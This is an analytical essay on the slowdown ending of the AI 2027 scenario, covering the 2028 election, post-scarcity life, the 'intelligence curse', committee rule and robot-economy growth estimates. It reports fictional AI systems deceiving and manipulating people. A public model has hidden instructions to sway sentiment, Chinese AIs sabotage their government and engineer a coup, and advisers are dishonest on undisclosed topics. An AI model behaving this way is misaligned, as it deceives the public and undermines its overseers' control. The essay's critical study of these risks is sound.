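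If the bargain holds, part of the universe belongs permanently to an AI that doesn't care about people. A later president or parliament couldn't renegotiate it, because Consensus-1 would refuse. The public greets the treaty with joy but has seen only the version written for it.

### The election of 2028

In March 2028 most Americans want AI development to stop. The Vice President, far behind in the polls, campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence, and Safer-4 arrives a month later. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the committee argues about who may use it. The members back different candidates and can all read the logs, so nobody can use it in secret. They decide to give both major parties equal access, partly from principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press.

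By September the Vice President leads by five points. The arms buildup has slowed, the government has released more information, and there is peace with China. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. The opposing candidate wants Congress to take control, and the Vice President replies that Congress is too slow. Most voters accept this, and the Vice President wins easily in November.

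AI 2027 describes this election as mostly fair. That holds for the advice each campaign receives, but the description leaves out the effect of the smaller superhuman version of Safer-4 that OpenBrain released to the public in May. The model had undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. A popular AI that does this probably helps the party that built it, even if the committee gives the campaigns equal help with their speeches.

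The MIRI writer objects to the story's calm politics for different reasons. The writer calls the lack of partisanship before the election "hopium" and expects that, with the government so involved in AI, Donald Trump would try for a third term. The writer thinks this would either end the cooperation or lead him to have the AIs secure his re-election. The writer also can't see what keeps the country stable when people fear oligarchy, relations with other powers are tense and some call owning an AI slavery. In the story, most of the stability seems to come from Safer-4's good advice and from growth so fast that almost everyone gains.

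### Life in 2029

The slowdown ending describes the economy in October 2028 almost word for word as the race ending does, including the workers who are happy to be replaced, but with Safer-4 in place of Agent-5, so an ordinary person that autumn could not tell which ending they were living in.

In 2029 robots become common. Fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases arrive, and the investor Peter Thiel gets a flying car. Cities become clean and safe. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries.

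Inequality soars at the same time. Many people who held the right AI investments become billionaires, and the existing billionaires become trillionaires. Everybody has enough, but robots can't make more penthouses in Manhattan, so the price of such things moves even further beyond the average person's reach. Even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny circle of people who control the AIs, and their wealth gives them very little say over where the world is going.

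Some people work in makeshift government jobs, and others live on a generous basic income. People begin to realize that AIs and robots will soon do almost everything, and that humanity could become a society of "superconsumers" who spend their lives in a haze of luxury and entertainment. Some want a public debate about alternatives. Others suggest asking the AI, now called Safer-∞ because it never stops improving, to help people choose. Opponents object that the AI is so persuasive that it would really be choosing for them. Supporters ask what the point of a superintelligence is if nobody may consult it on the most important questions. The story leaves this argument unresolved.

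The government mostly lets people find their own way. Many take to consumerism and are happy enough, while others turn to religion or to a hippie-style rejection of possessions. Most people get help from a superintelligent adviser on their phones. They can ask it about their life plans, and it does its best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". A superintelligent surveillance system, which "some would call dystopian", also operates, though it is mostly used against real crime. Safer-∞'s skill at public relations smooths over much of the remaining dissent.

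A few matters can't be left to individuals. A note lists some of them:

- who owns the resources in space
- what rights digital minds should have
- whether people may copy their own brains as often as they like
- whether they may use AI to convert their neighbors, or to make sure their children never lose their faith
- what the government may keep secret forever

The notes don't contain answers. Compared with what it expected in 2025, Kokotajlo's team expects life to change much more by 2035 and thinks the long run will be very good for most people.

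Rudolf Laine, a writer on the economics of AI, had described a similar world in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, but took a sadder view of it. Laine argued that, in the best case, the future is a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Everyone lives well, but nobody without capital can affect the wider world, since AIs are better at everything from poetry to philosophy. People matter because of what they or their relatives did before AI took over, as in a feudal society where a family owes its rank to an old battle. Laine thought readers should feel at least some horror at this.

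Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that a frozen class system is only one possibility. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, so thrift could matter a great deal. The widest gap might eventually be between people alive today, who would have had centuries to invest, and those born later. He added that with about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars, there is plenty of room for everyone else. If only prestige goods remain scarce, he doesn't think unequal ownership of them would be particularly harmful.

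These replies are mostly about money. Laine later added that the essay was mainly about the incentives that make a society care about its people at all, rather than the gap between rich and poor.

### The intelligence curse

Kokotajlo's team compares the America of 2029 to a poor country on top of giant oil fields, because almost all government revenue will soon come from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalizing them. A note links the comparison to an essay by Luke Drago, and Drago and Laine (2025) set out the full argument in *The Intelligence Curse*.

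In their view, states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes therefore gains from good schools, honest courts and reliable roads, which make people more productive.

A rentier state lives on a resource such as oil instead. It needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to the port, and it earns nothing extra from an educated population. Many such states have grown more slowly and stayed poorer than countries with more varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace human labor to create the same incentives everywhere, and they call this the intelligence curse. They think it will be stronger than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out and can also replace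 soldiers and officials. Oil states still need people for those jobs, and they have a long-term reason to develop other industries because their oil will run out.

They suggest looking at where a government's money comes from. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. When other governments start to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies, the curse is taking hold.

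One common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. Another objection is that companies need customers. Drago and Laine reply that states, companies and the very rich have goals such as holding territory or settling Mars, and can pursue them by trading land, energy and chips with each other, so much of the economy could run without ordinary consumers.

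The record of the oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" implies. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, nonetheless includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures. Its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. It urges governments to pass such taxes early, before they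 lose the incentive to care about people who no longer fund them.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and put down an uprising with cheap drones. Rulers who share out of fear can also stop once the danger has passed.

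Norway offers a more hopeful precedent. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and few countries fit that description. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

On this theory, America in 2029 ought to have a decent chance, and at first it does well. People get their basic income. One plausible reason, which Alexander gives, is that voters who reject wealth taxes while capitalism still drives growth may change their minds when they face "immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them forever". He thinks it pretty likely that governments will step in, and that high enough taxes would eventually even out the fortunes.

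Generosity also costs little in a world this rich. Drago and Laine worry that a state which taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income will fall behind rivals that don't. In the slowdown ending, the treaty eases that rivalry, and by 2030 American dominance has more or less ended it. But rivalry has also helped ordinary people in the past. The Intelligence Curse describes liberal democracy as partly a product of competition, since industrial states with free and educated citizens did better than the others. A government without rivals loses that reason to keep its citizens free and educated.

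So the basic income lasts as long as the rulers care at least a little about everyone else. In the debate about the race ending, human survival depended on the same condition, but a committee of people with families, friends and reputations is far more likely to meet it than Agent-4. The public couldn't do much, though, if the rulers changed their minds. People without jobs can't strike, and the surveillance system would detect a revolt in advance. The public can still vote, but that helps only if the committee has to respect the result.

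### 2030: a coup in China and a world government

Around 2030, surprisingly widespread protests for democracy break out in China, and the Communist Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, aided by drones, and democratic elections follow. The AIs in both countries had been planning this for years, and DeepCent-2 seems to have delivered what it offered to trade in 2028.

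Similar events happen in other countries, and most remaining conflicts either fade or end in America's favor. Countries join a highly federalized world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by America. Rockets launch, and people start to settle the solar system. AIs, thinking thousands of times faster than people, reflect on the meaning of existence and shape the values they will take to the stars.

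It is hard to say how much the Chinese public chose this. Many protesters presumably want democracy, and the new government holds elections. But two superintelligences planned the coup, and one serves a foreign government while the other serves nobody in China. Anyone who can arrange a popular, peaceful revolution abroad can probably also arrange one at home.

### Who rules

An appendix to *AI 2027*, "So who rules the future?", describes a committee that holds the real power in 2028 but leaves democratic politics mostly alone. The team doesn't think this can last. Intelligence is so cheap that ordinary people should be able to use AI to find out who runs their country, and they will then demand that the committee hand over control. The committee will have to agree or use its AI to end democracy, and the team considers both outcomes plausible.

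The committee might give up its power because some of its members want to. If others plot against democracy, these members can alert Congress or the press. The AIs are spread throughout the government, industry and the military, so Congress could do little if they were united against it. But a divided committee can't turn the AIs to one side's purposes, so Congress would have real influence. Some wavering committee members wouldn't want to defend the less democratic side in public. Once Congress shares control, the larger group probably contains more people who care about outsiders, and anyone hoping to seize power might be delayed until the next election. Control could then keep widening until it returned to the public.

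The other path starts with the kind of people who reach such a committee. Some have no moral objection to seizing power, and know it. They can purge colleagues who resist, outvote them, or buy them off. Others have done illegal or unethical things on the way up and fear what superintelligent investigators would find if power spread more widely. Safer-∞ also makes a power grab unusually easy. It might forecast that a given plan has an extremely low risk of failure, and it might find a plan without violence, as in China, or one that keeps elections but shapes public opinion so well that voters always choose what the committee wants.

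Past rulers have depended on people who might betray them. A separate appendix on power grabs describes how a dictator with loyal AIs could replace the security service, the civil service and eventually even the allies who helped with the coup.

That appendix also suggests defenses. Developers could train AIs to follow the law, or to stay out of constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. They could publish the principles by which AIs give political advice, share powerful abilities widely, and allow the most dangerous uses only when many people are watching. The committee's equal access for both parties and its shared logs are versions of the last two, though the only people watching are its own members and their staff.

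According to a note to the appendix on who rules, the committee would be subverting democracy if it permanently denied the public access to genuinely honest superintelligence. This test is hard to reconcile with the story's cheerful account of 2029, because the advisers on people's phones are honest except on certain topics. The story never lists those topics, so readers can't tell whether the committee is hiding a few weapon designs or its own hold on power.

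These facts explain why later accounts rarely treat the slowdown ending as a happy one, although people survive and prosper in it. The summary on the AI 2027 website labels its last stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover". It says the superintelligence is aligned with senior OpenBrain and government officials, who "thankfully" use it in a way that is largely good for the world. On the day of publication, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that successful alignment leads to rule by a "double-digit number" of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. He thought this group would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial", but that "technofeudalism" was still a fair name for the arrangement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), he summarized the two endings as "oligarchy or extinction".

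The label is useful because the prosperity depends on the goodwill of people whom nobody can remove, which an account of living standards leaves out. But Alexander goes further than the appendix when he writes of a "permanent" oligarchy, since the appendix leaves open the possibility that the committee gives up its power. The appendix adds that Safer-4 would have foreseen this choice, so the members most likely fought it out among themselves in 2028. By 2030 they probably all know whether their hold on power is stable, even if nobody outside the committee does.

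## Robot factories and special economic zones in AI 2027

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on a robot economy of AI-run factories, mines and machines that mostly produce more of themselves. In the slowdown ending, this economy funds the basic income, and in the race ending, it lets the AI do without human workers. But a superintelligence starts as software in a datacenter, so people still have to build its first factories in 2028.

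### Converting the car plants

In the slowdown ending, work on robot factories starts in February 2028, when America and China announce special economic zones (SEZs) where ordinary rules don't apply. American plants make about a million cars a month. OpenBrain sets out to buy a tenth of those plants and convert them, which *AI 2027* estimates might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so a fraction of a percent of its shares covers the price, and the owners expect huge profits from the new designs.

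The AI speeds up the conversion by watching every worker through cameras and telling each one, over a phone, which piece to install where. Other copies stay in constant contact with every supplier and track each delivery. In the race ending, the workers also wear augmented-reality glasses. Many have just lost jobs elsewhere and come for very high pay and a stake in the business. The designs are generations ahead of what people could have produced, so the workers follow instructions without needing to understand the whole design.

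Many of the new machines are advanced stationary machine tools, such as printers that make tiny metal parts. Large models in datacenters control the mobile robots over the internet, and the robots switch to a smaller onboard model when they lose the connection. By May 2028 they match or beat human dexterity in most kinds of movement. A robot can enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed.

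Some of the output goes to consumers and some to the military, but in the race ending most of it goes into building more factories. The likely returns explain why Wall Street invests trillions. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker and pays for itself in six weeks.

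At first the zones also grow by trading with the human economy, buying its steel and parts and stripping its old equipment. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully self-sufficient zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade shortens this time. Trade helps less once the zones together are as large as the human economy, because they need more ore and energy than it can sell them. By then they have already built the mining machines and solar panels to supply themselves.

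The two endings give different dates for reaching a million robots a month. In the slowdown ending, projections made in February put output at that level by mid-2028. In the race ending, the zones reach it by the end of 2028, although superintelligence arrives four months earlier than in the slowdown ending. The slowdown figure explicitly includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

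### Shenzhen and other real zones

The best-known real special economic zone is Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign investors in 1980 with lower taxes and looser rules than the rest of the country. By official figures, its economy grew by about 21% a year over the next four decades, doubling roughly every 3.7 years. Much of that growth came from the millions of workers who moved there from poorer parts of China. The zones in AI 2027 also draw in workers at first, but later they build robot workers, which is the main reason to think they could grow faster than Shenzhen did.

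The zones in AI 2027's race ending put a central planner inside a market economy, the reverse of Shenzhen, where China tried out markets inside a planned economy. Human planners struggled partly because they couldn't collect and use enough information about what every factory needed. An AI in contact with every supplier would have much less trouble with this.

Tesla's Shanghai plant is a rough guide to how much time a country could save by waiving rules. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Equivalent projects outside China typically take two years or more. Permits explain only part of this gap, because China also has experienced builders and nearby suppliers. Thousands of special zones now exist around the world, and many have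 attracted little industry. A government can waive a planning rule by decree, but it can't create a power supply or a skilled workforce that way.

In AI 2027, the AI provides what ordinary special economic zones lack. When the existing zones grow crowded in late 2029, governments around the world agree to host more, partly because the early investors have become trillionaires.

### Where robot production stands

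Actual production of humanoid robots is still small. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, the 2026 total would be around 64,000. They don't trust the trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing and few of the robots can do much useful work. Prices are already low, however. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500.

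Other robots are far more common than humanoids. In 2025 the world made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, which were mostly vacuum cleaners. That is about four million robots a month, so the scenario's million a month is impressive only if most of the machines can do skilled physical work. If they were all humanoids, the world would be making 12 million a year, 750 times as many as in 2025.

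Denain and Rivière estimate how fast humanoid production could grow if demand for useful robots surged at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. In the race ending, production reaches 12 million a year two years earlier.

These limits come from the time needed to set up factories and the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Retooling an American car plant takes six to ten months, so in the West converting plants is faster than building new ones. If each humanoid uses six planetary reducers, a common type, making a million humanoids a month would take 72 million reducers a year, about 24 times current world output. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if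 demand surges. The scenario would need most of that increase by the end of 2028, unless the AI designs robots that use fewer reducers.

But their estimate assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and it leaves out robots that build robots. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite. Its main precedent is the Second World War, when America converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In the scenario, a million superintelligences do the same thing about five times faster. Five is the team's reasonable guess after allowing for bottlenecks, and they are very uncertain about it. A note mentions Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's claim that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacenters in about a tenth of the usual time. The team took this with "a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

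The wartime figures in Denain and Rivière's report can be used to check whether the dates follow from that guess. American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the war, and fighter output 2.8-fold. At those rates, going from 100,000 to a million a month would take 18 months for tanks and 27 for fighters. Five times faster, it would take about four to five months, which is the time between February and mid-2028. Six to ten months of retooling would shrink to between five and nine weeks. The slowdown ending's schedule is therefore consistent with its own assumption, and the dispute is over whether superintelligent management would make the buildup five times faster.

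That may depend on what slows factories down. An AI on the phone could prevent a worker's mistakes, find a missing shipment, and plan so that nobody has to wait. But it couldn't get a gear-cutting machine that takes a year to build delivered in ten weeks unless the same methods were applied to the company that builds the machine and to that company's suppliers. Every step of the supply chain would have to speed up together, which the scenario assumes when it puts AIs on the phone with every possible supplier.

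*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, from a series of essays behind Binder's article, treats knowing what to build as the main open question and concludes that making known designs at scale takes only a few years. In *AI 2027*, the AIs design robots mostly in simulation. They still need real-world experiments, though far fewer than human experts would, and they can use large fleets of robots that companies have already built by 2027. Today's fleets, at least of humanoids, are much smaller than the scenario suggests.

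### A car factory, a fruit fly and an ocean full of algae

Once the first factories are running, growth depends on how quickly the robot economy can copy itself. AI 2027 starts from the ordinary economy, which doubles about every twenty years. Fast-developing countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten.

Its next comparison is a car factory, which makes about its own weight in cars in less than a year. The team estimates the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant from that of the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and the plant probably weighs less because a tall building needs stronger supports. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so by this estimate it produces its own weight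 in less than five months.

This is a weak argument on its own, because the factory is only the last step. Its steel, batteries and electricity come from other plants, whose weight the comparison leaves out. A car is also much easier to make than a car factory. AI 2027 partly allows for this by suggesting only that a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in less than a year.

Living things reproduce much faster. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double its mass in under a week. The *AI 2027* team basically agrees with the paper's account. The most extreme suggestion in *AI 2027* is a new kind of indigestible algae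 that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans within two months, while other organisms turn it into useful products for floating factories.

These examples show that physics allows fast self-replication, but not that anyone could soon build a machine economy that does it. A fruit fly eats ready-made food and makes only more fruit flies, while a robot economy has to make chips, motors and steel from ore. Nobody knows how long even a superintelligence would need to design something comparable to a fly. AI 2027 says machines might replicate as fast as these living examples "eventually", and its story uses a more modest rate.

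That rate comes from a single sentence in the appendix, where growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold (10^1.5), over a few years. A 32-fold speedup would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to about 7.6 months, so the economy would triple every year.

### Thirty million robots

It is possible to work out how many robots this would produce. Suppose the zones make a million a month at the end of 2028, as in the race ending, and output doubles every 7.6 months. After *t* months, the total number of new robots is

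1 million × (7.6 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/7.6) − 1).

That comes to about 22 million by the end of 2029 and 32 million by the end of March 2030, when the zones would be making nearly four million a month.

The world makes roughly 100 million cars a year, and a car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid robot, so thirty million humanoids would weigh only about 3% as much as a year's cars. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that assembling four million humanoids a month would take around 50 square kilometers of factory floor, a bit less than the area of Manhattan. Suppliers, mines and power plants would need much more space, but still far less than an ocean's area.

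Yet by early 2030 in the race ending, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that covering less than 2% of the oceans with solar panels would increase the world's energy use a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. At 7.6 months each, those doublings would take more than four years, even if the robot economy started out as large as the whole present economy, but the scenario allows about fifteen months.

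Materials would be a problem too. In the same calculation, those panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times as much as geologists have found or expect to find in usable deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that ordinary rock contains far more copper at lower concentrations, and that better technology could use less copper. Both points are plausible, but mining ordinary rock on that scale would first require a great deal of new machinery.

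The numbers could fit the story if growth keeps speeding up. *AI 2027* predicts that it will, because better robots build better factories. *The industrial explosion*, another Forethought essay, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. At the fast end of that range, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, the second 3.8, the third 1.9, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 15.2 months. Growth would become practically unlimited around the beginning of April 2030, very close to the story's date. At the slow end, growth first speeds up after five doublings, or 38 months, in early 2032.

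The story's date is possible only with the fastest feedback that the Forethought essay describes as likely. Real growth would also hit limits long before becoming infinite, because every doubling uses new materials that take time to mine and ship.

The 1.5 orders of magnitude describe growth in the whole economy, and the robot economy has to grow much faster than that while it is still a small part of the total. Robots are also a small share of what an automated economy makes, so it might help to count other products. If the zones mostly produced something thin that spreads over water, such as floating solar panels or the imagined algae, they could cover a lot of ocean without many robots. But AI 2027 never says this, and at its stated growth rate the oceans would fill years later than in the story, probably in the mid-2030s.

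A later date would change the timing of the race ending more than its outcome, since Consensus-1 has no rival and is willing to wait. But it does make killing humanity in mid-2030 look premature, because an AI so concerned with reliability would presumably build more robots first. The 7.6-month rate gives about 46 million robots by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot running almost nonstop works about five times as many hours as an employee, so these robots would do the work of perhaps 230 million people. Industry today employs several times as many, about a quarter of the world's workers.

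### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Binder's estimate is the most useful outside check because it uses actual data on trade between industries instead of the weight of a car factory. The data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder treats robots and chips as extra products that replace workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. The resulting doubling time is about one year, or well under two years with construction delays.

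Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories are of little use without workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. Robots that can build more robots remove this labor limit. If half of the output still went to people, the automated economy would double every 20 months.

This result assumes no new technology, so it supports *AI 2027*'s one-year doubling time for self-sufficient zones even without superintelligence. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other production methods, and gets a central estimate of four to eight months. The story's 7.6 months falls near the slow end of this range.

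Economists who forecast GDP usually arrive at much lower numbers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several of them. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only 0.93 to 1.16% to American GDP over ten years in total, or up to 1.56% with a large investment boom. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year once machines do all work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who isn't an economist by profession, suggests 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Expressed as doubling times, the growth rates compare as follows:

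| Case | Time to double |
|---|---|
| World economy today | About 20 years |
| 18% a year, after machines take over all work | 4.2 years |
| Shenzhen, 1980 to 2019 | 3.7 years |
| 30% a year, in Aschenbrenner's forecast | 2.6 years |
| Automated industry, 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Automated industry, 2017 methods, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Growth depicted in *AI 2027* | 7.6 months |
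| Automated industry with better methods | 4 to 8 months |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Binder counts physical output and avoids converting it to GDP, because goods that machines make in huge quantities become very cheap and so add little to GDP. Physical output is the better measure for the zones, because tanks and satellites work the same way whatever they cost. Acemoglu's forecast concerns AI roughly as capable as the models of 2023, so it doesn't really compete with the others.

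*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It models the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the tasks machines can't do become "weak links" that keep total output finite even if output of the other tasks is infinite. The size of the effect depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity were one half and machines became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, weighted by importance, total output would only double. If all the workers from the automated half moved to the other half, output would reach four times its original level, then stop growing until people got better at the remaining tasks or machines learned to do them.

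*Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) objects that if human-only tasks still limit production, then AI can't yet do everything people can, so the argument describes a world before artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay also answers the claim that society would adopt the technology slowly. If the economy's potential doubles every year while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, then after five years potential output is 32 times the starting level, and 3.5% of that gap is more than the original economy. From then on, actual output also roughly doubles each year, though it stays at only about 3% of potential.

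Binder replies similarly that if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could all move to that task, and production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. Binder thinks somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The weak-links argument and Binder's tables also differ less than their results suggest. An input-output table assumes that every input is essential and that none can replace another, which is the strictest version of weak links. The automated economy in Binder's tables still doubles every year, because it can make more of everything it needs, including its workers. Weak links would therefore slow the zones only if they needed something that the economy couldn't make more of. Human services are the most obvious candidate, and they could well hold back GDP, since people may always want human nurses or singers, but a factory zone doesn't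 need those services. Binder's approach is therefore a better fit for the question that *AI 2027* raises, how fast robots and factories could spread, provided that robots can do all the physical work.

Oil is the hardest input to scale up. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, there isn't enough oil for an economy ten times the present size. A commenter replied that companies already make oil from coal and gas, though they would have to make far more, and that building factories and machines depends less on oil than on other fossil fuels. Binder's article also predicts that cheap oil will run out after the economy grows severalfold, but estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels entirely would still have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

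The boom's fast start is harder to defend than its later speed. Binder also modeled the transition from today's economy, which has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In this model, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, and robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods rise in the short run because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The zones in AI 2027 grow much faster at their start in 2028, but Binder leaves out superintelligence, which is what makes the fast start possible in the scenario.

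One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects an even longer wait, guessing that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. The participant compares the robots to Waymo's self-driving taxis, which basically work but will still take years to replace most drivers. At a 7.6-month doubling time from the end of 2028, the zones would have made their 100 millionth robot by early 2031 and their billionth by early 2033. These views differ largely because they make different assumptions about management. Waymo's human staff have to raise money, build depots and win permission city by city, while the zones don't require permits and the AI is supposed to do the rest.

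Governments could keep their permit rules. Binder expects regulation to slow the boom but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If an American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in neighboring states, and a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a single country that waived its permit rules could soon have most of the world's industry. These arguments count strongly against a ban by one country alone, but less against a ban by the countries that make the chips. In *AI 2027*, only two countries have AI that could run such an economy, and they waive the rules because each fears the other. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same two countries agree to cap the number of robots instead.

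## How the authors of AI 2027 chose and defended their endings

Most of the schedule for the robot economy depends on one guess, that superintelligent managers could convert factories five times faster than wartime America did. The endings contain many guesses like it. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean made them by starting in the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until the story reached an end. According to the preface to *AI 2027*, they threw the draft away and started again many times.

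They also ran tabletop exercises, in which eight to 14 people role-play a crisis for four hours, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The game begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because this is the last period for which its predictions feel anywhere close to robust. Most games reach superintelligence, but in different ways. Sometimes the governments do nothing and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI is aligned in some games and misaligned in others. Every game has cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

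The team had seen many endings before it settled on two. The scenario's front page gives the number of exercises behind the text as about 25, while the *About Us* page gives "more than a dozen". The players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The exercises probably taught the team more about governments and companies than about superintelligence, because all the players were human.

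More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of experts on AI policy and technical research. Being listed in the acknowledgments doesn't imply agreement with the scenario. The list includes both Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, who recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic about current AI methods.

The team published five research supplements, on compute, when a superhuman coder might arrive, how fast AI might progress after that, what goals AIs might develop, and security. These mostly support the story up to the October 2027 vote. None covers peace treaties, basic income or how a committee shares power, so the endings depend much more on the games and the team's judgment.

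### What the team claims for each ending

The team wrote the race ending first, as the continuation it found most plausible. It then returned to the same vote and looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control. A footnote in *AI 2027* calls this harder, because the writers had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. The race ending is therefore a guess about what would happen, while the slowdown ending is a guess about the most likely route to a good outcome.

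Neither ending is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee is right to slow down, but it rejects many other choices in both endings. In a note after the slowdown ending, the project says that this ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and shows how people might muddle through with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like this, and asks them to sketch what they want in about ten pages. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028, though it wrote them to explain what America must do to stay ahead in AI. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team recommended an international deal and a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

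AI 2027's stated aim was predictive accuracy, but its writers hope it turns out to be wrong. If enough people heed its warning, the forecast will fail, so accuracy is an awkward measure of its success.

The team's main defense of so much detail is that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. That has worked for 2025 and 2026. It will work less well for the endings, because at most one of them can happen, and neither will if no committee ever holds such a vote. The bets that the team took with its critics show the same problem. In its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the team reported two:

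- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.
- Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. If it does at least as well by April 2028, Kulveit pays $800, and otherwise Kulveit receives $100. Those terms make sense only for someone who gives the scenario less than one chance in nine.

Most other proposed bets depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team asked for bets on what would follow if one happened, which would have tested the endings more directly.

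Working out a whole story in detail also helped the writers notice connections they had missed, and they compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. But detail persuades people more than it should. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though the detailed story cannot be more likely.

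### Why America comes out ahead

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. Compute then decides the contest, because the merger of American companies gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up AI research 200-fold and its Chinese rival 150-fold, and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by a further 40%. Because of this advantage, Safer-4 gets most of space and freedom to act as it chooses on Earth in the secret treaty.

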